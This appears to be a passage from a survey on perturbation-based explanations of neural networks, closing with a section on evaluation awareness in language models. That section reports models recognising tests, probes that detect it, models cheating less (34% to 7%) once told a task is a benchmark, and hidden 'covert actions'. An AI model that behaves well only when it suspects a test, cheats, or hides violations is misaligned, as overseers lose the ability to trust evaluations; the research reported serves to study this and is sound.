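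*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of removing each token, using a number of runs that does not grow with the prompt's length. The method gives each token a masking level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully masked). A backward pass computes the gradient for all the levels at once, which gives the part of each effect that is proportional to the level. The method estimates the rest by changing many levels together in random combinations, and it individually removes the tokens whose effects are most uncertain. Halving the permitted error slightly more than doubles the number of runs.

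The guarantee requires the model to be "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between tokens are weak. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this in a model with one billion parameters. Each of their runs takes more compute than an ordinary one.

Deleting words often leaves an ungrammatical sentence, and so does replacing them with a special token. A method called ReAgent uses a second language model to fill in plausible words instead. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, average over every token $t$ that could stand in a position, weighted by how likely the model considers it given the rest of the prompt:

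$$A_i = \ln \frac{p(r \mid c)}{\sum_t p(t \mid c_{-i})\, p(r \mid c_{i \to t})}.$$

Here $c_{i \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in position $i$. Suppose only two tokens fit there, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the response has a probability of 0.5 with the first and 0.1 with the second. The weighted average is 0.46. The score is 0.08 if the prompt contains the first token and −1.53 if it contains the second.

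A negative score therefore means that other tokens would have made the response more likely. In one prompt that began with "Passage", a small Llama model gave a muddled answer about the launch of a space probe. The second half, "age", had a negative score, and "entence", as in "Sentence", scored higher. When Shilpika and colleagues made this change, the model clearly gave the year as 1997. The method requires a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position, although they suggest using only the most likely tokens.

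Natural replacements also change what the score measures. In the door-sensor data, when one sensor is 1, the only plausible value for the other is also 1. Replacing either sensor's value alone therefore changes nothing, so both scores are zero.

An analyst can also search for a counterfactual edit, which is a small edit to the text that changes the model's answer. In a film review, this might be changing "a gripping plot" to "a dull plot". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two such methods. MiCE searches for edits that flip a classifier's prediction, and Polyjuice generates a variety of realistic edits. A successful edit shows one change that was enough to flip the answer, but there may be many others.

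### Which scores predict the model best

A score that describes how a model depends on its input should predict the effect of removing other combinations of parts. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four methods for language models on this test. ContextCite, much like LIME, fits a sparse linear formula to the effects of randomly removing passages. AttriBoT removes one passage at a time, and TracLLM combines such removals with a search designed for long texts. TokenShapley calculates Shapley-style scores from the model's internal activations.

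The table shows how well each method's scores predicted the relative effects of different removals. A perfect ranking would score 1. TyDiQA and HotpotQA are collections of questions with supporting text, and CNN/DM consists of news articles to summarise.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, TyDiQA | Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | Llama 3 8B, CNN/DM | Qwen3 32B, TyDiQA | Qwen3 32B, HotpotQA | Qwen3 32B, CNN/DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
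| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

ContextCite did best throughout, though its lead over AttriBoT nearly disappeared on the larger model. Trinh and colleagues point out that this test favours ContextCite, which was fitted to the effects of random removals. Their warning is fair, but of the methods tested, ContextCite is still the best choice for predicting the effects of such removals.

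The order changed when they measured whether the model answered correctly instead of how likely its original response was. They used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with six supporting passages. Adding all six passages raised Qwen3 32B's accuracy. The model kept all of that gain with only the three passages TracLLM scored highest, and 78% of it with the three ContextCite scored highest. Across three models and three numbers of passages, TracLLM had the best combined score for keeping and removing passages in seven of nine comparisons.

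Low scores are hard to interpret in either test, because a passage may contain the right fact and still score near zero if the model could already produce that fact without the passage.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their own method with occlusion, LIME, ReAgent and two gradient methods. They measured how far the response's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring tokens, and how much of that probability remained when they kept only those tokens. Their method was usually the best or close to it. But they used only seven prompts and six models, none with more than two billion parameters, so the comparison can't establish a general ranking of the methods.

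### Reading the same changes inside the network

These methods also work when $f$ is the activation of a unit rather than the model's output. The same perturbed inputs then show what that unit depends on. Since a forward pass computes every activation, one set of perturbed inputs provides occlusion scores for all the units.

In the door-sensor network, this explains the strange score of −5. Removing $x_2$ from (1, 1) lowers $h_2$ from 1 to 0 and raises $h_3$ from 0 to 0.5. Since the output doesn't use $h_2$, the whole effect comes through $h_3$. An analyst who saw only the output could not distinguish this path from a direct connection between $x_2$ and $y$. The noise average can also be applied to $h_3$. The average random input, weighted by the activation of $h_3$, is (0.875, 0.125), which shows that the unit responds when the first reading is high and the second is low.

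Zeiler and Fergus did this with their grey square, recording both the classifier's output and the channel in the fifth layer that responded most strongly to the picture. On the Pomeranian, the output and the channel were both most sensitive to the face. On a picture of a car, the channel responded mainly to the writing on the car, but the classifier depended most on a wheel. On a third picture, the channel responded to human faces, while the classifier depended on a dog. The most active channel is therefore not always the one that matters most for the answer.

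They also covered the same part of the face in five pictures of dogs and compared how the activations changed. In the fifth layer, covering an eye or the nose changed the activations more consistently across the pictures than covering a random area did. The share of activations whose changes had opposite signs in two pictures was about 7% for each eye and 8% for the nose, compared with 11% for random areas. This suggests that the layer represents corresponding parts of different dogs similarly, although nobody had labelled eyes or noses in training. By the seventh layer, the difference between face parts and random areas had nearly vanished.

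Dür, Filzmoser and Rauber built a similar tool for text. It removes a word from a pair of sentences and shows how every other word's activations change in each layer. When they removed a noun, the words that changed most were those grammatically linked to it, such as a preposition that referred to it. The output alone would have shown only whether removing the noun affected the result.

Researchers can also alter parts of an input instead of removing them. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues (2021) describe Perturber, a program that lets users alter a three-dimensional scene and see how the predictions and the activations of chosen neurons change. When they removed the texture from a model of a dog, an ordinary classifier classified it as a piggy bank, and the activations of two neurons that normally respond to dogs fell. A classifier trained to resist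 adversarial examples still classified it as a dog. The lower activations showed that the ordinary classifier had relied on texture to detect the dog, which helped explain its mistake.

Internal readings can also show why scores differ between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether scores from an open language model can explain a closed one. The researchers removed sentences from passages paired with yes-or-no questions and compared the effects in different models. At the output, the median agreement between models' scores was 0.451 for sentences and only 0.168 for single words. Inside the models, removing a sentence changed the main stream of activations by a similar amount from model to model ($r^2 = 0.86$), but whether the change pushed towards "yes" or "no" was much less consistent ($r^2 = 0.20$).

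## When do explanations based on perturbed inputs fail?

Any score computed by removing part of an input assumes that the model handles the altered input sensibly. Most image classifiers are not trained on photographs with grey squares in them. If covering a dog's face with a grey square lowers the probability of "dog", the face may have been important, or the network may behave erratically on pictures with squares, and the output looks the same either way. Synthetic pictures have a similar problem, but it is easier to overlook in a photograph with a patch missing, which still looks fairly ordinary to a person.

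### Retraining without the removed pixels

Researchers used to check attribution scores by deleting the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the network's accuracy fell. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that such a fall is weak evidence that the scores are right. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But new networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the useful information, and the original network had failed mainly because the altered pictures were unfamiliar.

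Hooker and colleagues turned this into a test called Remove and Retrain, or ROAR. It uses an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five new networks on the modified training pictures. The further their accuracy falls, the better the method has identified informative pixels.

On three collections of photographs, gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and often did worse. They also did no better than an edge detector that doesn't use the network. Averaging the scores over 15 noisy copies of each picture, a method called SmoothGrad, didn't help. But squaring the scores before averaging them, or taking their variance, did far better than a random ranking.

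These results are striking, but they concern the retrained networks, and an attribution method is supposed to explain the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection, and describes ROAR as more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset. An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues used to validate their test shows the difference. Each case has 16 inputs,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

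and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The list $a$ is zero except in its first four places, so only four inputs contain any trace of $z$. The noise $\eta$ affects all 16, and $\epsilon$ is separate noise for each.

Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model and removed the twelve uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until those twelve were gone. They count the result with retraining as a success because the ranking was the worst possible one, and it is a success if the aim is to find inputs that carry information about the label. But a linear model can use the twelve uninformative inputs to estimate $\eta$ and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing the twelve damages a model that works this way, so the fall in accuracy without retraining may reflect the model's real dependence on them.

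These explanations can also fail when inputs contain duplicate information. If an engineer removes one of two door sensors and retrains the network, the other sensor still provides the same information, so neither seems to matter. Hooker and colleagues therefore remove inputs in stages and look for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test's scores. This bias might partly explain the success of the two best methods, which tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. A retrained network can often infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but it can't infer a whole missing object.

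### What stands in for a missing word or patch

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think that the usual objection is badly put. They argue that the reason a particular trained model's confidence fell is unambiguous, because somebody replaced part of the input and this model responds to that replacement with lower confidence. Training on the altered input would have produced a different model.

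Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on factors such as the random initial weights. Suppose someone trains a language model to judge whether single words are positive or negative, then explains its judgement of "awful" by replacing the word with a special mask token. The explanation compares the model's outputs for "awful" and for the mask, but no training example taught the model what to output for a mask.

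Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words. They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two classification tasks, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They treated a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text was closer to the model's training data. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or blocked the model's attention to the removed tokens. In sentiment classification, replacing a token's embedding with zeros was up to 10.45 points worse than using the mask token for BERT, and deleting the token was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa.

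Averaging the predictions over plausible substitute words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, although these substitutions produce the most natural text. A plausible substitute can introduce new, misleading evidence, for example when "dull" replaces "gripping" in a film review. So accuracy may be a poor measure of how foreign an input is to the model.

The choice mattered much less after what Hase and colleagues call counterfactual training. They added a second copy of every training text, with the same label but 50% to 95% of its tokens removed. This made BERT up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and 0.7 points less accurate on ordinary texts.

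After counterfactual training, the explanations looked worse by the usual measures. One of these, sufficiency, is the confidence that the model loses when it gets only the words an explanation selects. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Hase and colleagues tried random selections of words and kept the best. The loss was −1.54 points for the ordinary model, so it was slightly more confident with most of the text missing. After counterfactual training, the loss was 15.38 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that good scores are easier to reach on unfamiliar inputs because some selection of words will push the model's confidence to an extreme. If so, some of the best-scoring explanations of ordinary models score well mainly because the model behaves erratically on such inputs.

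When part of an image is replaced, the replacement can itself act as evidence for a label. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches of 16 by 16 pixels in ImageNet photographs. With half of each picture missing, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The model labelled a picture of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", which the grid of black squares resembles. Predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the picture was missing, most of the new labels were largely unrelated to the original.

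A vision transformer splits a picture into patches and can process any number of them, so an analyst can leave some out instead of painting over them. With patches left out, a small vision transformer mostly kept its original label or changed it to a related one, such as "sea slug" for a flatworm.

Jain and colleagues also compared LIME explanations with random ones by removing the patches that each ranked highest. The ResNet's predictions changed no faster with its own explanations than with random ones, whereas the transformer's own explanations were clearly the best for that model. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half their patches missing largely solved the problem, but an analyst who retrains the network is again explaining a different one.

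Changing the colour of the squares does not solve the problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight baseline colours. The highest-ranked patches from any two colours overlapped barely more than those from two random explanations.

The choice of baseline also matters in the door-sensor network. The table explains the output on (1, 1), first with 0 as the baseline value for each sensor and then with 0.5, the average reading:

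| Baseline | Occlusion, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Shapley values, $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Integrated gradients, $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 and −5 | 4.5 and −2.5 | 2 and 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

With the average as the baseline, removing the second sensor gives (1, 0.5), where $h_3$ is just short of becoming active. The three methods therefore agree, and they describe the network's ordinary behaviour well. But neither sensor ever reads 0.5, while (0, 0) makes up half the natural data. Even a baseline that is an ordinary input can produce strange combinations when the analyst mixes it with another input.

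Integrated gradients with a black baseline also give every black pixel a score of zero, even if the network identifies a black cat by its colour. This happens because each pixel's score is proportional to its distance from the baseline.

### Correcting the model's confidence

If retraining takes too much compute or would change the model they want to explain, analysts can try to correct its outputs instead. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) shows that classifiers become miscalibrated on the perturbed inputs that explanations use, and that this distorts the explanations' scores.

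They start with the value of a set $S$ of input parts, which they define as how much lower the model's average loss is when it gets those parts than when every part is perturbed. With the usual cross-entropy loss, this value is

$$v(S) = D(P_Y \,\|\, f_\emptyset) + I(f_S; Y) - \mathrm{CE}(f_S).$$

The first term measures how far the prediction for a fully perturbed input is from the true label frequencies. It is the same for every $S$, so it doesn't affect comparisons. The mutual information $I$ measures how much the predictions based on $S$ reduce uncertainty about the true label $Y$. The last term is the calibration error of those predictions. A set of parts can therefore score badly because it contains little information or because the model is overconfident when it gets only those parts.

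Suppose two labels are equally common and the parts in $S$ are useless. A calibrated model would give each label 50%, for an average loss of 0.69. If the model instead gives the same label 90% every time, the average loss is 1.20. The difference of 0.51 is calibration error, and it makes the useless parts look harmful.

The remedy that Decker and colleagues propose, ReCalX, builds on a standard method called temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores $z_k$ by a constant $T$ before they become probabilities:

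$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

With raw scores of 2 and 0, the first label gets 88% at $T = 1$ and 73% at $T = 2$. Analysts normally fit a single $T$ on ordinary inputs, but ReCalX fits a separate $T$ for each level of perturbation, such as 0–10% or 10–20% of the input replaced. Decker and colleagues used 200 validation examples, with ten perturbed copies of each example at every level.

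The table shows the largest calibration error at any level for four image classifiers, with zeros as the baseline:

| Classifier | Uncorrected | Single temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| Vision transformer | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

The single temperature made the vision transformer worse, so good calibration on ordinary pictures doesn't carry over to perturbed ones.

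Whether better calibration produces better explanations is a separate question. Decker and colleagues prove a bound on the average squared difference between a model's actual scores $\phi$ and the scores $\phi^*$ it would have if it were perfectly calibrated. For $d$ parts, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\frac{1}{d}\lVert \phi - \phi^* \rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathrm{CE}_{\max} + \sqrt{8 \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

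The second term does not shrink as calibration improves, and at 95% confidence it is 4.9. Shapley values for a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the average squared difference can never exceed 4. The bound is therefore correct but guarantees almost nothing in practice, and the evidence for ReCalX has to come from the experiments.

On a dataset about electricity, Decker and colleagues removed the three inputs that the corrected Shapley values ranked highest and retrained the models. The loss rose by 33%, compared with 24% when they used the uncorrected ranking. Their earlier paper, *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), found that ReCalX made explanations agree better with the regions of a photograph that people consider important for classifying it.

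However, both tests measure whether an explanation highlights parts of the input that are informative about the true label. If a network relies on the snow behind a husky, its explanation should highlight the snow, but doing so would not raise the explanation's score on either test. Temperature scaling also never changes the order of the labels. If a network classifies a half-covered flatworm as a crossword puzzle, ReCalX lowers the network's confidence in "crossword puzzle" but still ranks that label first.

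### Filling the gap with something plausible

The most direct fix is to replace the missing part with something that could really have been there. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) uses this approach to test attribution methods. Suppose a classifier's first choice for a photograph is "flatworm" and its second is "sea slug". An image generator, Stable Diffusion, repaints the 10% to 50% of the picture that an attribution method ranks highest, using the prompt "sea slug". The method scores well if the classifier's answer changes to "sea slug", but a change to any other label, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count. The score is also lower if the attribution map for the new label highlights areas that the generator left unchanged and that had no link to that label before the repainting.

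Cohen and colleagues compared their test with older ones by including random maps, which any useful test should rank well below real attribution methods. They put each test's results on a common scale from 0 to 1 and measured the average distance between the real methods and the random map:

| How the test alters the picture | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
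| Deleting pixels | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blurring | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

On the three convolutional networks, repainting was the best at separating real methods from random maps, though on the ResNet it was only slightly better than blurring. On the vision transformer, it was no better than blurring. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad first on the convolutional networks, while two methods that highlight more compact regions did better with repainting.

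A map should at least score far above a random one, but it can do so simply because it is compact. The generator can paint a sea slug into one large region much more easily than into patches scattered over the picture, and random maps are scattered. Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between maps on which their repainting test and an older test disagreed, and the participants mostly preferred the map that did better on the repainting test. This shows that the maps look convincing, but it doesn't establish what the classifier used.

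Realistic replacements have other drawbacks. The generator has to be able to draw the replacement, and Stable Diffusion could reliably draw only 661 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, as judged by the ResNet. Repainting is also slow, and it makes the explanation depend on two models, so an error by the generator can be mistaken for a property of the classifier.

The generator may also put back what the analyst removed. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TimeX++, a method for explaining classifiers of data such as heart recordings. TimeX++ learns a mask that selects the important stretches of a recording, and a generator that turns the selection into a complete, realistic recording, so that the classifier isn't given recordings full of gaps. The generator is trained to produce recordings that resemble real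 data and lead the classifier to give its original answer. A generator trained this way could add signs of a heart condition to a recording even if the mask had selected the wrong stretch, which would make the mask look correct.

### True to the model or true to the data

Making perturbations realistic can also change what the scores mean. One version of Shapley values fills each unknown input with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known inputs. The realistic version averages the model's output only over cases that match the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

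The door sensors could hardly be less independent. For the output on (1, 1), the calculation runs as follows:

| | Realistic | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither reading known | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $x_1 = 1$ known | 2 | 4.5 |
| Output with $x_2 = 1$ known | 2 | 1 |
| Output with both known | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley value of $x_1$ | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Shapley value of $x_2$ | 0.5 | −1.25 |

In the free version, if we know only that $x_1$ is 1, then $x_2$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the average of 7 and 2 is 4.5.

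The realistic version gives half the credit to a sensor that has no effect in ordinary operation. It would give the same scores to any network that outputs 0 on (0, 0) and 2 on (1, 1), including $y = 2x_1$ and $y = 2x_2$, because it never uses an input on which these networks differ. The free version gives scores of (1, 0) for $y = 2x_1$ and (0, 1) for $y = 2x_2$.

Some researchers conclude that explanations should be true to the model. If a bank's model calculates a loan decision from income alone, an explanation that attributes the decision partly to the applicant's postcode is false, however closely postcodes and incomes correlate. An applicant who moved house because of it would not change the decision. Planning for a broken sensor also requires testing the model on inputs that the data don't contain.

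Others want explanations to be true to the data, and they can object that the free version's −1.25 describes how the network responds to readings that never occur. Someone studying loans rather than one bank's software may also want to know that decisions follow postcodes, whether directly or through other inputs, and so might a regulator worried about discrimination. A developer can also build a model so that explanations based on free perturbation hide what it relies on.

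For questions about how a network works, the case for being true to the model seems stronger, because the realistic version cannot detect an input that the network ignores. The realistic version is also hard to compute for large inputs. Hardly any two photographs have the same left half, for example, so the analyst has to estimate the average output with another model. The free version, however, does not describe how the network ordinarily operates. On the natural data, the network behaves exactly like $y = 2x_1$, but the free version gives scores of 2.25 and −1.25 instead of 1 and 0.

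*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that part of this conflict has no solution, because no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When inputs are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different inputs, as $y = 2x_1$ and $y = 2x_2$ do. A faithful ranking puts $x_1$ first for the first model and $x_2$ first for the second. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, and a complete ranking must place one input above the other. A computer has checked the proof. The realistic Shapley values avoid the contradiction by ranking the two inputs equally, which gives up completeness.

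### Explanations that change when the input hardly does

Many explanations also change sharply when the input changes by an amount too small to matter. Decker and colleagues measured this for four image classifiers, using a sensitivity score that is higher when tiny input changes alter the explanation more. On DenseNet121 with zeros as the baseline, ReCalX reduced the maximum sensitivity from 1.649 to 1.101 for LIME and from 2.649 to 1.535 for Kernel SHAP. The improvement was sometimes much smaller, as with occlusion on the same network, where the maximum fell from 0.777 to 0.776.

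Poor calibration is therefore one source of instability, but there must be others. LIME and Kernel SHAP usually sample their perturbed copies at random, so two runs can produce different explanations of the same picture. Occlusion doesn't sample at random, and its sensitivity was lower than theirs for all four classifiers, which is consistent with random sampling being another source of instability.

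Sometimes an unstable explanation describes the network correctly. At (1, 0.51), $h_3$ is inactive, and the gradient of the door-sensor output is (2, 0). At (1, 0.49), $h_3$ has just become active, and the gradient is (12, −10), although the output rises only from 2 to 2.1. Both gradients are correct because the network responds differently on the two sides of the boundary. A smoother explanation would be more stable but would hide this difference.

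### What a score implies about changing an input

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing an input would increase the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input doesn't matter. People often make both inferences.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

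With a single input, completeness forces the score to be $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. Take $x = 0.5$ and $x' = 0$, and consider two functions made of straight lines between these points:

| $x$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_a(x)$ | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $f_b(x)$ | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both functions get a score of 1, but a small increase from 0.5 raises $f_a$ and lowers $f_b$. If both functions equaled 1 at the baseline instead of 0, both would score zero, although their outputs would still change with the input near 0.5. The score depends on how the output changes between the baseline and the input, but the user is asking how it changes near the input.

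Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a statement about tests. Suppose a user sees only the score and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near $x$, such as rising or falling. Let specificity be the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity the probability of correctly recognising the second, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

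A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the score can guarantee a better combination.

The theorem also assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, which is nearly always true of a black picture or a whole training set. It further assumes that the class of possible models includes functions like $f_a$ and $f_b$. This requirement is mild too, because large enough ReLU networks can represent any function made of linear pieces.

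As with the theorem about synthetic pictures, the result concerns the worst case, and training might rarely produce such models. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and prove that under certain baselines the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. Shapley values and integrated gradients predicted the effect little better than guessing.

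Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than these two on simple tabular data, but every method performed about as well as guessing on images. The image result is less worrying than it sounds, because each input was a single pixel, and hardly anyone uses an attribution map to predict the effect of changing one pixel.

Shapley values and integrated gradients satisfy the requirements claimed for them, but the theorem shows that meeting those requirements isn't enough to answer questions about nearby changes. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Scores remain reliable when the model is linear. The gradient remains reliable for sufficiently small changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues also prove. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion is not complete.

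For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times to answer it. At (1, 1), the second door sensor, $x_2$, has a Shapley value of −2.5 with zeros as the baseline, which suggests that a slightly lower reading would raise the output. But the network outputs 2 when $x_2$ is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 or 0.5. The output is 3 at 0.4 and 7 at 0. These seven runs show how the output changes as $x_2$ falls, which the Shapley value does not show, although they only cover cases where the sensors disagree.

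## Does a model behave differently when its input is a test?

Recording a model's activations does not change what it computes, because the software only copies values that the forward pass has already produced. A language model might behave differently if its prompt or training data mentioned that someone was monitoring it, but that information would cause the change, not the copying.

A constructed input changes the model's circumstances. With an image classifier, the main worry is that the input is unfamiliar, like a photograph with a grey square in it. A capable language model may also represent the fact that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and its answer may depend on this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example from 2024, in which Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval test that part of the text might have been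 "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

A model might recognise an input as a test partly because the input is familiar. For example, a school maths problem from a popular benchmark may be very familiar because copies of it are all over the internet. An unfamiliar input is not necessarily a test, since real users can make bizarre requests.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

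The simplest measure is how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

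These counts miss whatever a model doesn't write down, so some researchers ask it directly. EvalDetectBench contains 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. After each transcript, the model answers up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score is the share of "test" answers. The benchmark reports the AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the twelve models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had found up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents.

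Asking a model whether a transcript is a test may make it more likely to say yes. Suppose two test transcripts score 0.8 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. If each test transcript is paired with each real one, the test transcript scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If the wording of the questions adds 0.2 to every score, the order stays the same and so does the AUROC. But if the wording mostly raises the scores of ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC falls. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested.

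A model's apparent awareness of a test can depend heavily on the question it is asked. On two benchmarks built from realistic coding and office tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 0.05 or less on a question about the motivation behind the interaction, but above 0.89 on a question about its origin. It seems to have classified the same transcripts as both practical work and benchmark material, a difference that a single "awareness" score would hide.

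The third approach is a probe on recorded activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs from 16 pairs of short prompts, one announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations at the last token of prompt $x$, the probe's direction and score are

$$v = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left[a(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a(x_i^{\text{test}})\right], \qquad s(x) = a(x) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

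A low score means the activations look more like those for the evaluator prompts. In each of six open models, the probe separated real chat messages from questions in an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Benchmark questions also differ from chat messages in style, which may account for some of this separation.

On the same honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe scores hardly predicted which outputs contained such a sign, with rank correlations below 0.19 in every model. The rarity of these outputs limits how high the correlation can be. If 5% of outputs mention a test, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would reach only about 0.38. But in four of the six models, the probe did no better than a random direction. A model's written output is therefore a poor guide to its probe scores,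 and vice versa. Written mentions of a test increased when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side during a run, so the direction has some influence on the output.

### What the newest models suspect

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers tests of frontier models before their release. In one test, an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases. This is far above the rates for the 2025 models, though the tests differed. The figure doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because it might consider the same possibility just as often in real tasks.

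Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, gives a stricter measure. During an audit, an investigator uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal signals, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the signals connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results: 43% of transcripts reached that threshold for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

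cheema objects that the card hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a serious gap. A model that suspects a test and is more careful as a result makes the test look too reassuring, whereas one that suspects a simulation and gets careless makes it look too alarming. The 43% could include both.

### From suspicion to changed behaviour

To find out whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, researchers need to vary the suspicion while keeping the task the same. One way is to run the same prompt with and without a sentence that identifies it as a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. The added line described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Another way is to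 edit the model's written reasoning, as Schoen and colleagues did in 2025 with an OpenAI reasoning model. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* gives their results for covert actions, which are violations that the model hides.

| What changed | Behaviour measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark line added, Claude Fable 5.2 | Cheating | 34% | 7% |
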